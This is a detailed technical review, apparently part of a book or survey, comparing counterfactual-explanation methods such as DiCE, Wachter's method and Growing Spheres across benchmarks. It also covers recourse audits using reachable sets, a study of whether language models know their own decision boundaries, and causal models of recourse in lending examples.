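### CARLA's data, models and measures

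The benchmark uses three datasets. Adult, which here has income data on 45,222 people, and COMPAS, which covers about 10,000 criminal defendants, were also used to test DiCE. For COMPAS, the models predict whether a defendant has a high risk score. The third dataset, Give Me Some Credit, covers 150,000 borrowers, and the favourable prediction is that a borrower will avoid serious financial distress for two years. The benchmark treats some features as immutable, including age, sex and race in Adult and age in Give Me Some Credit.

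For each dataset, Pawelczyk and colleagues trained a logistic regression and a neural network with hidden layers of 18, 9 and 3 neurons. They then looked for a counterfactual for each person with an unfavourable prediction. They requested only one from DiCE, so the table K in its objective has a single entry, which is always 1. The determinant of K is therefore 1 wherever the counterfactual lies, and the benchmark doesn't test DiCE's ability to generate diverse counterfactuals.

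Success is the share of counterfactuals that are valid, and the violation count is the number of immutable features that a counterfactual changes.

*Redundancy* counts unnecessary changes. The program restores one changed feature to its original value, leaves the rest of the counterfactual alone and runs the model again. If the decision is still favourable, that change was redundant. The program repeats this for each changed feature separately.

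In the loan example, a counterfactual with $26,000 more salary and $5,100 more in the bank has a redundancy of 2 because either change alone is enough, though the applicant can't drop both. A counterfactual with $12,500 more salary and $2,500 more in the bank has a redundancy of 0, although $5,000 more in the bank would have been enough alone. Zero redundancy means that the applicant can't drop any single change, but another counterfactual might change fewer features.

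*yNN* measures agreement with neighbours' predictions. For each valid counterfactual x′ᵢ, the program finds the five nearest cases xⱼ in the data and checks whether the model gives them the same decision:

yNN = 1 − (1/5n) Σᵢ Σⱼ |h(x′ᵢ) − h(xⱼ)|

Here n is the number of valid counterfactuals, and h is 1 for a favourable decision and 0 for an unfavourable one. If three of a counterfactual's five neighbours receive favourable decisions, that counterfactual contributes 0.6 to the average. The measure ignores how far away the neighbours are, so a counterfactual student with an impossible grade average could score 1 if the five nearest real students all received favourable decisions.

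### Results for the neural networks

| Dataset | Method | Success | Redundancy | yNN | Violations | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Wachter | 0.50 | 4.45 | 0.23 | 0.83 | 15.72 |
| Adult | DiCE | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| Adult | Growing Spheres | 1.00 | 3.77 | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Give Me Some Credit | Wachter | 1.00 | 6.56 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.02 |
| Give Me Some Credit | DiCE | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.90 | 0.27 | 0.28 |
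| Give Me Some Credit | Growing Spheres | 1.00 | 6.64 | 0.40 | 0.17 | 0.01 |

Of the three methods, DiCE makes the fewest redundant changes and has the highest yNN, while Growing Spheres is the fastest and changes the fewest immutable features.

Wachter's method failed for half the people in Adult when the model was a network, but for nobody when it was a logistic regression. This fits the earlier point that networks can have local minima, unlike linear scores. The failures probably also explain the network's long average time of 15.72 seconds. Successful searches on the other models took only a few hundredths of a second. If they were as quick on the network, each failure must have taken about 15.72 / 0.50 = 31 seconds. On COMPAS, 34% of the searches on the network failed and the average time was 10.90 seconds, which gives 32 seconds per failure. Since the two figures are so close, the failed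 searches probably ran into a fixed time limit, and a shorter limit would have made the method look much faster.

The methods differ in yNN because their searches stop at different distances from the decision boundary. Wachter's method and Growing Spheres look for points just across it, where many neighbours are still on the unfavourable side. DiCE tends to go further, because its gradient version has a safety margin and its random version samples from a wide range. A high yNN therefore partly reflects how far a method goes past the boundary.

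The values also depend on how common favourable outcomes are. About 24% of people in Adult have high incomes, while 93% of borrowers in Give Me Some Credit avoid distress. Five borrowers picked at random would usually include four or five with favourable predictions, so a yNN of 0.40 on that dataset is very low.

### Redundant changes and broken restrictions

Wachter's distance should favour changing few features. But a numerical search rarely returns a feature to exactly its original value, and the redundancy metric counts even a tiny leftover change.

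Growing Spheres probably produced so many redundant changes because CARLA's version seems to lack the second stage, which undoes the smallest changes. Give Me Some Credit has eleven features, one of them fixed, and the average counterfactual had 6.64 redundant changes. The second stage would have had to stop almost immediately in most cases to leave that many. The high redundancy is therefore poor evidence against Growing Spheres as Laugel and colleagues published it.

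Violations are unsurprising for Wachter's method because CARLA's version cannot keep features fixed. DiCE and Growing Spheres can, and the paper does not explain why some of their counterfactuals still changed immutable features.

The violations recorded for Growing Spheres may come from the data processing. On Give Me Some Credit, where only age is immutable, its violation rate was 0.17 for both the network and the logistic regression. If the search had been changing people's ages, the rate would probably have differed between the models. Converting ages to a common scale and back can introduce tiny rounding differences, which an exact comparison would count as changes.

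On COMPAS, DiCE's counterfactuals for the network changed an average of 1.03 immutable features, which rounding can hardly explain. The paper's listed settings for DiCE include its two weights and the number of counterfactuals, but not which features to hold fixed, so DiCE may have been run without that restriction.

### A comparison with the original Growing Spheres code

*On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* compares the same three methods on 3,755 predictions from 21 datasets. Growing Spheres ran on Laugel and colleagues' own code, including the second stage. DiCE ran in its random-sampling mode, and Wachter's method came from mlxtend, another Python library. The models were XGBoost ensembles, which sum the outputs of many small decision trees, and ReLU networks with hidden layers of 16 and 8 neurons. A counterfactual counted as a success only if it was valid and every feature stayed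 within the range found in the data.

| Model | Method | Success | Features changed (mean) | Seconds (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trees | Wachter | 92.2% | 20.6 | 41.1 |
| Trees | DiCE | 99.97% | 2.3 | 0.5 |
| Trees | Growing Spheres | 100% | 3.5 | 5.5 |
| Networks | Wachter | 89.4% | 20.1 | 4.2 |
| Networks | DiCE | 100% | 2.1 | 0.4 |
| Networks | Growing Spheres | 98.3% | 9.8 | 27.6 |

The paper's own method guarantees that no smaller subset of the changed features would be enough to change the prediction. It changed about two features on average for both kinds of model, and DiCE came close to that. According to InterpretML's *Generating counterfactual explanations with any ML model*, random sampling gives less sparse results as the user requests more counterfactuals. This comparison, like CARLA, needed only one counterfactual per case, so DiCE may look sparser here than in normal use.

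Growing Spheres changed almost three times as many features for the networks as for the trees. Its second stage works best when few features affect the decision near the input, as is common with shallow trees. The clearest case is promoters, a DNA dataset with 58 features. Its tree model uses only one feature, and Growing Spheres changed exactly one every time. For the network trained on the same data, it changed 15.9 features on average.

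Another test measured how often counterfactuals include unnecessary changes. For each counterfactual, a solver found a set of features whose values guarantee the decision whatever values the others take. Changing a feature outside that set was unnecessary. The solver found at least one such change in 0.7% of Growing Spheres' counterfactuals for trees and 6.1% for networks, compared with 22.6% and 9.2% for DiCE and 99.2% and 82.6% for Wachter's method. This test misses some changes that CARLA's redundancy measure would detect, so the two sets of figures aren't directly comparable. Still, Growing Spheres does better than DiCE here, which supports the idea that CARLA's version lacks the second stage.

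The speed ranking is also reversed. Growing Spheres was the fastest in CARLA, but here it took 11 times as long as DiCE on trees and 68 times as long on networks. Its second stage needs extra queries, and the code draws 2,000 points from every shell. Some datasets have up to 60 features, so the search may have to go through many shells.

Success rates depend heavily on which datasets a benchmark includes. Wachter's method failed 294 times on trees, and 191 of those failures came from one dataset, threeOf9, which has nine yes/no features. Without it, the success rate would have been 97%. Growing Spheres failed 63 times on networks, 51 of them on a 54-question questionnaire about divorce. Since the method ignores feature ranges, these failures may have been valid points outside the range of the data, so they do not necessarily contradict its guarantee of validity.

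### CEL: more datasets, but no Growing Spheres

*CEL* (Furman, Lenkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) compares 14 methods on 18 datasets, using the same models and data preparation throughout. The 14 include Wachter's method and DiCE but not Growing Spheres. The benchmark uses five-fold cross-validation, which shows how much the results vary with the split. It splits the data into five parts, trains on four and explains cases from the fifth, then repeats this until every part has been the test set.

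CEL measures plausibility with a normalising flow, a neural network it trains to estimate the density of the data at any point. Unlike yNN, this measure gives a low score to a counterfactual far from all real cases, even if its nearest neighbours have favourable predictions.

Furman and colleagues also conclude that no method is best on every measure. They report that Wachter's counterfactuals are close to the original inputs but may lie where data are sparse, and that DiCE's are among those that change the fewest features.

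The charts support the statement about DiCE. Support for the one about Wachter's method is harder to find, because the main comparison of classifiers covers seven methods but not his. Wachter's method appears only in the charts for regression, where the task is to raise a numerical prediction by 20% of its range. The text there describes its counterfactuals as more plausible than those of the one competing method, with a high average log-density of 8.50. The running times don't match either, at 7.4 seconds in the regression results and less than one second in the conclusion. The complete results are in a supplement, and classification may differ from regression.

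The statement is still plausible, because nothing in Wachter's objective favours regions with many real cases. The low yNN on Adult in CARLA also supports it.

### How preparation and settings change the results

CARLA and CEL use different versions of the Give Me Some Credit dataset. CARLA's version has 150,000 borrowers, 93% of whom avoid financial distress. CEL's has 16,714, split evenly between the two outcomes.

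Suppose a borrower has a 90% chance of avoiding distress according to the full data, or odds of 9 to 1. Balancing the data by removing favourable cases divides these odds by 93/7, or about 13.3, leaving odds of 0.68 to 1, or a 40% chance. At a 50% threshold, an accurate model trained on the full data would accept this borrower, but one trained on the balanced data would refuse. The two benchmarks therefore test explanations for different groups of refused borrowers.

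How features are coded also affects the comparison. CARLA reduces each categorical feature to two values, the most common one and everything else, so a person's country becomes "US" or "non-US". A change from one foreign country to another then doesn't count as a change. Some methods need a yes/no feature coded as two columns, and others as one. Pawelczyk and colleagues trained a separate model for each format, with the same settings, so the methods in their benchmark did not always explain exactly the same model.

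Papers also use the same names for different algorithms. In *Robust Counterfactual Explanations under Model Multiplicity Using Multi-Objective Optimization* (2025), "Wachter" is SLSQP, a general-purpose optimiser, with a fixed λ, and "DiCE" is the library's genetic mode. *FCA-Guided Counterfactual Explanations for Multi-Modal Breast Cancer Diagnosis* (2026) reports that a Wachter-style search on a random forest changed 61.6 features on average, and attributes this to the lack of a sparsity constraint. However, its version replaces Wachter's L1 distance with a squared distance, which tends to spread changes across many features, so the result is weak evidence about the original method.

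A single mode of one library can give very different results on different data. DiCE's random mode, for example, had 55% validity on Markou and colleagues' law-student data and 93% to 98% on their three other datasets.

Average distances can mislead when success rates differ. In *Tabular Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations* (2025), Wachter's counterfactuals had the smallest average distance on a lending dataset, but only 75% of them were valid. If the average covers only valid results, a method can look better because it fails for the people farthest from the boundary. Including failures also distorts the average, since a point that stops short of the boundary is closer than any valid one. A fairer comparison uses only the people for whom both methods succeed.

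### Asking a language model instead of searching it

When a language model makes the decision, a user can ask it what would have changed the decision. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) tested how well this works with seven models, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7.

The researchers built three small datasets that contain every combination of a few features. One is for predicting whether a person earns more than $50,000, given age and education. The other two have four features each and are for predicting whether a house costs more than $1.5 million and whether a patient has heart disease. The datasets have between 1,600 and 1,936 rows. Each model classified every row, so the researchers knew its whole decision boundary and could look up the nearest counterfactual for any case.

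They then asked the model to change each input so that its own prediction would flip. One version of the request set no other condition, while the other asked for the smallest possible change and explained how to measure it. To check validity, they gave the changed input to the same model in a new conversation, so that its earlier answer could not influence the prediction.

The main measure was excess distance, which is how much farther a valid answer lies from the input than the nearest counterfactual does. Distance is the average change across all features, with each change divided by that feature's range in the dataset. A distance of 1 means that every feature changes by its full range.

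| | No further condition | Smallest change requested |
|---|---|---|
| Validity on income data, average of all models | 97.1% | 36.3% |
| o3's validity | 100% on all three datasets | about 40% |
| o3's excess distance (income, houses, heart disease) | 0.16, 0.42, 0.50 | 0.02, 0.01, 0.02 |
| Exact nearest counterfactual, average of all models and datasets | 2.9% | 14.9% |

When the models were not asked for the smallest change, they usually gave valid answers, but with far larger changes than necessary. When o3 had to make a house expensive enough, 46% of the time it chose the largest house in the dataset, which had 10,000 square feet, five bedrooms, four bathrooms and four floors. When the researchers asked for the smallest change, most answers stopped short of the boundary. No model found the exact nearest counterfactual in more than 32% of cases on any dataset.

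Mayne and colleagues checked several possible causes. Rewording the request in 20 ways made little difference for Llama 3.3 70B on the house data. An unstable boundary wasn't the main cause either, since 91.4% of that model's invalid answers stayed invalid under all 50 rewordings of the income question. Arithmetic wasn't the obstacle for the strongest models, as o3 always identified which of four cases was closest to a given one.

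The models' reasoning offers a better explanation. In 30 samples, DeepSeek-R1 70B never tried to predict its own answer to an altered case, and it often wrote about the boundary of some other model that it couldn't inspect. Instructions to predict its own answers step by step raised validity only from 21.4% to 23.3%. All seven models date from 2024 or 2025, so newer ones may do better.

A search avoids this problem because it doesn't rely on the model to predict its own behavior. A language model can be queried like any other classifier, and a program that tested each candidate in a new conversation would have rejected every invalid answer. For the house data, 1,600 queries were enough to find the nearest counterfactual for every case, which is fewer than the number of points Growing Spheres draws from a single shell in Laugel and colleagues' settings. Trying every combination is practical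 only when there are few features and each takes a limited number of values.

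## Audits of feasibility: features people cannot change and refusals with no way out

CARLA's violation count treats age as immutable, so a counterfactual that adds a doctorate without raising the person's age passes the check, even though earning a doctorate takes years. Mothilal and colleagues checked DiCE's output on the Adult-Income data for such impossible combinations. Their two rules were that a higher degree requires a higher age and that nobody can lose a degree.

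Nearly 80% of the counterfactuals changed the person's education, and more than a third of those, or about a quarter of all the counterfactuals, broke a rule. Most of the violations added a degree without making the person older. For people who already had a master's, doctorate or professional degree, about half of the counterfactuals changed it to a lower one. These counts are minimums, because the two rules allow a counterfactual that makes someone ten years younger with the same degree.

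Markou and colleagues report worse results for DiCE's random-sampling mode. Only about 12% of its counterfactuals on Adult satisfied similar rules about age and education, though on another census dataset the share was around 90%. Random sampling alone does not easily explain the low figure, because picking a random age between 17 and 90 would make a 40-year-old younger less than a third of the time. Markou and colleagues don't report whether they gave DiCE the rules, so the 12% is weak evidence about what DiCE can do.

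Mothilal and colleagues' filter can only choose among profiles the search has already produced. If half of all candidates are infeasible and the failures are independent, all four candidates in a set will fail one time in 16. In practice the failures are linked because every candidate starts from the same person. Someone with a doctorate, for example, may get four proposals to give it up. An empty result therefore doesn't show whether a feasible counterfactual exists.

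### Searching only among possible actions

Ustun and colleagues build limits on what a person can change into the search. For each feature, an auditor lists the changes the person can make, and these lists together form the action set. For example, someone with five credit cards can go down to three but not to half a card, and no change to age is permitted.

For a linear classifier, the cheapest successful action is the solution to an integer program:

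minimise Σ c_jk v_jk, subject to Σ w_j a_jk v_jk ≥ gap, with at most one v_jk equal to 1 for each feature j

Here a_jk is the k-th permitted change to feature j, c_jk is its cost and w_j is the feature's weight in the score. v_jk is 1 if the action includes that change and 0 otherwise, and the gap is how far the person's score falls short. Users can add rules, such as allowing only one feature in a group to change. In Ustun and colleagues' experiments, a commercial solver found the lowest-cost action, or proved that no action existed, in less than a tenth of a second.

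When the features can change independently, the proof only requires adding up the effects of the most helpful permitted change to each feature, which is easy to do by hand. Suppose the loan applicant can raise their salary by at most $10,000 and their balance by at most $2,000. Their highest possible score is then 200,000 + 10,000 + 5 × 2,000 = $220,000, which is below the $225,000 threshold, so they have no recourse.

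For audits, Ustun and colleagues define the cost of an action as the largest shift it makes in any one feature, measured in population percentiles. A minimum cost of 0.25 means that every successful action moves some feature by at least 25 percentiles. The measure ignores how many features change, so shifting ten features by 20 percentiles each has the same cost as shifting one by 20.

The lists of options that applicants would see use a different cost, the logarithm of the ratio between the share of people above the applicant before the change and the share after it. Moving from the 90th to the 95th percentile halves that share, from 10% to 5%, while moving from the 50th to the 55th only reduces it from 50% to 45%. The move near the top therefore has a cost more than six times as high.

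### Who lacked recourse in three credit models

Ustun and colleagues audited models that predict whether 30,000 credit card customers will default on their next payment. They assumed that people could change their spending and payments, and could increase their education but not reduce it. They trained nine logistic regression models with increasingly strong L1 penalties, which push the weights of less useful features to zero.

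The penalty hardly affected accuracy but greatly affected recourse. With weak penalties, everyone the model refused could change something to get approved. Stronger penalties removed features that people could change, leaving some customers with no way to get approved. For those who still had recourse, its median cost rose from 0.20 to 0.39. The obstacle was a feature recording whether the person had ever defaulted, which nobody can undo. Ustun and colleagues suggest replacing it with one that records only recent defaults, so that old ones stop counting.

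Their next audit used the Give Me Some Credit data to imitate a lender with few young customers. They trained one model on 112,500 borrowers and another on the same borrowers without the 14,380 who were under 35, and set both to approve 10% of applicants. The median cost of recourse for young adults was 0.14 under the first model and 0.66 under the second, which shows that a model can offer recourse that hardly anyone could achieve.

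The same audit shows that an action set is only as sensible as its assumptions. The audit allowed every feature except age and number of dependents to change in either direction. One of the changes it listed for a 28-year-old was going from zero to one payment made 60 to 89 days late, which is possible, but no lender would want to recommend it.

On the German-Credit data, the difficulty of recourse differed between men and women with the same repayment outcome and similar predicted risk, even though the model did not use gender. Fang, Chen and Ansell (2026), in *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions*, found a similar gap in mortgage data, where rejected women needed larger weighted changes than rejected men to reach approval, even under models that met standard fairness criteria such as equal approval rates. Penalizing this gap during training cut it by more than half and changed the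 model's predictions modestly.

### "None found" and "none exists"

Suppose a 58-year-old has had a bank account for two years. Lender A approves anyone under 60 with at least four years of account history. Lender B uses the same rule but also approves anyone with at least eight years of history, whatever their age.

A program that tries every whole-year change of up to three years in each feature finds ten valid profiles for either lender, with ages from 55 to 59 and four or five years of account history. All ten are impossible because the applicant also ages as the history grows, and will be 60 by the time it reaches four years. A filter deletes all ten, and the program reports the same failure for both lenders.

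The applicant can reach only the profiles (59, 3), (60, 4), (61, 5) and so on. Lender A refuses all of them, so no recourse exists. Lender B also refuses the applicant now, but it approves (64, 8), which the applicant can reach in six years.

Kothari, Kulynych and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction without Preclusion*, turned this kind of enumeration into an audit that works with any classifier. They call the full list of profiles that a person can attain the reachable set. The procedure is:

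1. Write down the constraints, including links such as the one between account history and age.
2. Use an integer program to find the smallest permitted action, and add the resulting profile to the list.
3. Exclude that action and solve again, until no permitted action remains.
4. Run the model on every profile in the list.

If the model accepts at least one profile on the list, the person has recourse. If it refuses them all, the person has no recourse if the list is complete; otherwise the audit is inconclusive. Reachable sets grow quickly with the number of features, so the program splits the features into groups that can change independently, lists each group's options and combines them. The lists don't depend on the model, so an auditor can reuse them to compare several models.

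An auditor can sometimes prove that an applicant has recourse without running the model on the profiles the applicant can reach. Suppose the data contain 1,000 people who repaid their loans, and the applicant can reach the profiles of 60 of them. A model that wrongly refuses fewer than 6% of those who repaid refuses at most 59 of them, so it must accept at least one of the 60 reachable profiles.

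Complete enumeration requires discrete features, so Kothari and colleagues divided continuous features into ranges. Sampling could extend the method to continuous features, but it would show only that recourse is unlikely, not that it is impossible.

### Impossible advice and missed routes

Kothari and colleagues used reachable sets to check DiCE and the solver by Ustun and colleagues on three credit datasets. Their constraints, which were meant to hold for everyone, included physical limits, consistent coding of categories and no changes to protected attributes. The percentages in the table are shares of the people each model refused.

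| Dataset | Model | No recourse exists | DiCE proposed an impossible action | DiCE found nothing, but recourse exists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FICO home-equity credit | Logistic regression | 22.2% | 34.4% | 21.0% |
| FICO home-equity credit | XGBoost | 22.3% | 42.1% | 21.1% |
| FICO home-equity credit | Random forest | 31.3% | 29.5% | 19.8% |
| German-Credit | Logistic regression | 7.4% | 16.6% | 0.9% |
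| German-Credit | XGBoost | 7.1% | 23.1% | 0.0% |
| German-Credit | Random forest | 28.6% | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Give Me Some Credit | Logistic regression | 15.6% | 34.6% | 4.7% |
| Give Me Some Credit | XGBoost | 16.5% | 34.7% | 5.0% |
| Give Me Some Credit | Random forest | 0.2% | 57.7% | 2.3% |

For the XGBoost model on the FICO data, 77.7% of refused applicants had some route to approval. DiCE returned an action for 57.3% of refused applicants, but only 15.2% got one that satisfied the constraints, and the other 42.1% got an impossible one. The remaining 42.7% all got the same message, that DiCE had found no counterfactuals, although about half of them had no recourse and the other half had a route that DiCE missed.

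Impossible advice does more harm than an error message because nothing shows that the method has failed. About 27% of the people this model refused received an action that changed five or more features at once, and a reader would struggle to check the links between so many features by eye.

Ustun and colleagues' solver, which works only for linear models, proposed impossible actions to 41.1% of refused applicants on the FICO data, 40.7% on Give Me Some Credit and 2.2% on German-Credit. It can prove that no action exists, but only when each constraint applies to a single feature. On the FICO data it found no action for 14.1% of refused applicants, all of whom lacked recourse. Another 8.1% also lacked recourse, but the solver gave them actions they could not carry out.

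The share of people without recourse depends on which changes the auditor allows. On German-Credit, Kothari and colleagues treated the size and length of the loan as fixed. The options that Ustun and colleagues listed for applicants in the same dataset mostly involved asking for a smaller, shorter loan. If applicants may do that, some of the refusals that Kothari and colleagues counted as final probably aren't. An audit can also undercount people without recourse, because real applicants face personal limits that no general list contains. It can therefore show that a model shuts people out, but it cannot certify that everyone has a way to change the decision.

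Models with similar accuracy can differ in how often they leave applicants without recourse. On the FICO data, the random forest and XGBoost ranked applicants about equally well, but 31.3% of the applicants refused by the random forest had no recourse, compared with 22.3% for XGBoost. A lender could avoid some of these cases by choosing XGBoost.

### What happens when the methods receive the constraints

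One possible defence of the three generators is that they can all accept constraints, such as a list of features to hold fixed. Kothari and colleagues tested this defence for DiCE and for Ustun and colleagues' solver by adding constraints in stages. The figures are for the logistic regression on the FICO data.

| Constraints given to the method | DiCE: impossible | DiCE: missed recourse | Ustun's solver: impossible |
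|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed features, whole numbers and valid ranges | 50.3% | 14.6% | 95.5% |
| The same, plus features that can change in only one direction | 34.8% | 21.7% | 41.1% |
| All constraints, including links between features | 34.4% | 21.0% | 41.1% |

The reply is partly right. One-way constraints removed almost a third of DiCE's impossible proposals and more than half of the solver's. But DiCE also missed more of the people who had recourse, and adding the links made almost no difference, because neither method could enforce them. With only the simplest constraints, the solver found an action for 99.9% of refused applicants, although 22.2% had no recourse.

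In the example of the two lenders, programmers could extend the existing interfaces to search over the number of years the applicant waits and calculate both age and account history from it. All three generators could work with such a variable, at least when the model's score is smooth enough for the gradient methods. Growing Spheres could also reject infeasible draws during the search and keep expanding, instead of filtering at the end. It would then eventually reach Lender B's eight-year threshold, if its step limit allowed.

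It would never settle the case of Lender A, however, because a search that keeps failing doesn't prove that there is nothing to find. Ustun and colleagues make this criticism of Wachter's method. They also describe the method as limited to changes observed in the training data, but the published version uses gradient descent, which creates new profiles. A practical audit would use a generator to propose options, an integer program to check whether each is reachable, and enumeration if none of them are.

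### How many changes to one feature would work

*Feature Responsiveness Scores* (Cheon, Wernerfelt and colleagues, 2024) uses reachable sets to test whether changing a particular feature could reverse a decision. Lenders in the United States must give refused applicants the main reasons for the decision, and many choose them with SHAP, a method that divides a prediction among the features. A feature can contribute heavily to a refusal even though changing it would not reverse the decision.

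The responsiveness score of a feature is the share of permitted changes to it that lead to approval. In an invented example, a 24-year-old applicant has three loans and no guarantor. Reducing the loans to two or to none would lead to approval, but reducing them to one would not, so the score for loans is 2/3. Finding a guarantor would lead to approval, so that feature scores 1. Age scores 0 because the applicant can't change it.

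For one person refused by an XGBoost model on Give Me Some Credit, the four features with the highest SHAP values were all either immutable or had a responsiveness of 0. Only monthly income and having several credit lines could reverse the decision. If every feature has a responsiveness of 0, either the person has no recourse or approval requires changing several features together. The auditor cannot distinguish these cases from the scores alone and needs the full reachable set.

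Cheon and colleagues interpret the score as the probability that a random change to the feature succeeds. But people don't choose their salaries at random, and the score also depends on the permitted range. In the loan example, suppose the salary can rise from $75,000 in steps of $5,000. With a ceiling of $100,000, only one of the five possible raises is enough, so the score is 0.2. With a ceiling of $200,000, 21 of 25 are enough and the score is 0.84, although the applicant still needs a raise of $25,000.

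### Distance is not effort

Even a complete list of possible actions does not show which one is easiest. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) argue in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* that generators rely on easily overlooked assumptions, including that a change in a feature corresponds clearly to something a person can do. "Raise your income by $25,000" could mean asking for a promotion, changing careers or taking a second job, which differ greatly in difficulty.

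The training data alone can't show how hard it is to change one feature compared with another. Dividing by the median absolute deviation (MAD) makes a change count as small if people differ widely in that feature. But people may differ widely in wealth because some inherited it, which doesn't make saving any easier for the rest. Measuring changes in percentiles has the same weakness, since by default Ustun and colleagues treat a one-percentile change as equally hard for every feature. Their program does let an expert set different levels of difficulty.

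Barocas and colleagues also question the assumption that a feature matters only to the decision at hand. A second job that secures the loan may leave the applicant less time with their children, and no distance between credit profiles includes that. A model's output also doesn't always move in one direction as a feature changes. The 24-year-old is told that two loans would be few enough for approval, but is refused after paying off one more to be safe.

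Wachter and colleagues partly anticipated these objections. They wrote that the choice of distance should depend on the case, and that a program could calculate changes in income and career together to keep the result realistic. This answers the complaint about any particular distance formula, but it also requires someone to supply information about effort that the data do not contain.

### Constraints that differ from person to person

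The applicant is the obvious source for that information. In *From Universal to Individualized Actionability*, Budde, Majumdar and colleagues (2026) measured how recommendations change when each person can rule out features. They used a partly synthetic loan dataset with four changeable features: income, savings, loan amount and loan duration. They simulated each person's constraints at random.

They compared an exhaustive grid search with a neural network that they trained to produce recommendations quickly. Both accounted for the effects of one feature on another. The grid search had to return a plausible profile, meaning one at least as probable under the data as the person's own. The network favored plausible profiles but did not have to return one.

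| Features each person can change | Grid search: valid | Grid search: mean cost | Network: valid | Network: plausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 95.9% | 0.057 | 99.9% | 88.6% |
| 3 | 79.6% | 0.070 | 99.5% | 68.9% |
| 2 | 53.9% | 0.078 | 99.1% | 48.1% |
| 1 | 22.0% | 0.077 | 83.6% | 25.8% |

With two changeable features instead of four, the grid search failed for almost half the people. The network still found valid recommendations, but more than half of them led to implausible profiles.

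The cost column makes the problem look milder than it is because it covers only valid recommendations. People who would have needed large changes drop out of the mean when they lose their last option for recourse.

Asking people to rank the features, without ruling any out, was much less damaging. The grid search still succeeded for 95.9% of people, at a mean cost of 0.070 to 0.074. The share of people whose recommendation included their least preferred feature fell from 61%, but was still between 39% and 49%, depending on how heavily the program weighted the ranking. Such a recommendation is useless to anyone who cannot change that feature at all. Budde and colleagues therefore want programs to ask separately what a person can't do and what they would rather not do.

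An audit that ignores personal constraints can also miss inequality. In another simulation, Budde and colleagues assigned people a race at random, so race had no effect on their finances or on the model. They then made the features that are easier to change available mostly to one group. Differences in cost and plausibility appeared between the groups, and an audit that assumed everyone could change the same four features would have missed them.

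## Causal analysis: what happens when one feature affects another

In the loan example so far, a raise has left the applicant's bank balance unchanged. But people who earn more usually save more. Karimi and colleagues, who devised the example, assume that people in this population save 30% of their salary:

balance = 0.3 × salary + U

U stands for everything else that affects the balance, such as an inheritance or an expensive car. A $10,000 raise now adds $3,000 to the balance. The score rises by $10,000 + 5 × $3,000 = $25,000, which brings it to exactly $225,000, and the bank grants the loan. The usual counterfactuals are a $25,000 raise or $5,000 more in the bank. An applicant who followed the salary advice would therefore look for a raise two and a half times as large as necessary.

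Side effects can also cancel the benefit of an action. Karimi and colleagues' other example is an agricultural team choosing where to plant a rice paddy. Each 100 metres of elevation lowers the temperature by about 1°C. Suppose a model predicts 0.2 tonnes more rice for every extra 100 metres and 0.2 tonnes more for every extra degree. A counterfactual generator holds the temperature fixed, so it may recommend a site 100 metres higher. That site would be a degree colder, so the predicted yield would stay the same.

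Plečko, Wang and Bareinboim (2026), in *Causal Algorithmic Recourse*, give a case in between. A lender grants a loan if income exceeds spending by at least 1 unit, and an applicant has an income of 1 and spending of 0.5. If every extra unit of income raises spending by α, the applicant needs an extra income of:

0.5 / (1 − α)

The required raise is 0.5 if spending stays the same, 1 if α is 0.5, and 2.5 if α is 0.8. If spending rises at least as fast as income, no raise is enough.

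### Abduction, action and prediction

A structural causal model has one equation per feature. In the loan example, salary depends only on background factors, and the balance depends on salary and U. The matching causal graph has an arrow from salary to balance. The balance is a *descendant* of salary, which means salary affects it directly or through other features.

To predict what an action would do for a particular person, Karimi and colleagues use three steps from the work of the computer scientist Judea Pearl:

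1. **Abduction.** Work out the person's background factors from their actual data. The applicant earns $75,000 and has $25,000, so U = 25,000 − 0.3 × 75,000 = $2,500.
2. **Action.** Replace the equation for the feature that the person acts on. Here, salary = $85,000. The equation for the balance stays as it was.
3. **Prediction.** Recalculate everything else with the same background factors. The balance becomes 0.3 × 85,000 + 2,500 = $28,000, and the score becomes 85,000 + 5 × 28,000 = $225,000.

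The result is a structural counterfactual, and abduction makes it specific to this applicant. Someone with the same salary but a U of zero would have only $25,500 after the raise, and the bank would still refuse them.

An action can also add to a feature without replacing its equation. Suppose the applicant gets a $5,000 raise, keeps saving 30%, and receives $2,500 from a relative. The raise adds $1,500 to the balance and the gift adds $2,500, bringing the balance to $29,000 and the score to $225,000. A program that instead fixed the balance at $27,500, the old balance plus the gift, would leave out the new savings and predict a refusal. Karimi and colleagues note that whether an action should add to a feature or replace its equation depends on the feature. Injected insulin adds to what the body produces without switching off its own regulation, whereas a greenhouse can stop altitude from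 affecting a crop's temperature.

### When acting on a counterfactual leads to it

Suppose a person makes exactly the feature changes in the nearest counterfactual. Karimi and colleagues prove that, in general, the person ends up with the counterfactual profile if and only if the changed features have no causal descendants among the features the person leaves alone.

The proof uses a formula for any feature i that the person doesn't act on. If background factors simply add to the rest of the equation, then:

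new value = old value + f_i(new values of its causes) − f_i(old values of its causes)

If none of the person's actions affect feature i, its causes keep their old values, the last two terms cancel, and the feature stays the same. If an action affects one of its causes, the two terms usually differ and the feature changes. The words "in general" cover exceptions such as equations with flat stretches, where a small change in the cause has no effect.

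In the loan example, the balance has no descendants, so adding $5,000 to it leads exactly to the counterfactual. The $25,000 raise also adds $7,500 in savings, which brings the salary to $100,000 and the balance to $32,500, for a score of $262,500. To match the counterfactual for the raise, which has a balance of $25,000, the applicant would have to get rid of the new savings.

The applicant still gets the loan, clearing the threshold by $37,500. Karimi and colleagues say that recourse is guaranteed only if the changed features have no causal descendants, but an applicant who misses the exact profile may still be approved. If side effects raise the score, the only harm is wasted effort, but if they lower it, as in the rice paddy example, the advice can fail.

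### Recourse by minimal interventions

Karimi and colleagues therefore propose searching over actions and checking the decision after their effects have followed:

minimise cost(a; x) over all feasible actions a, subject to h(x_a) being the desired decision

Here x_a is the structural counterfactual that action a leads to. The cost covers only what the person does, not the effects that follow. With MADs of $20,000 for salary and $6,600 for balance, the $10,000 raise has a cost of 0.5, and adding $5,000 to the balance has a cost of 0.76. The raise has the lower cost but leads to a profile farther from the original, because it also increases the balance by $3,000. Its distance is 0.5 + 3,000 / 6,600 = 0.95, compared with 0.76 for the balance change.

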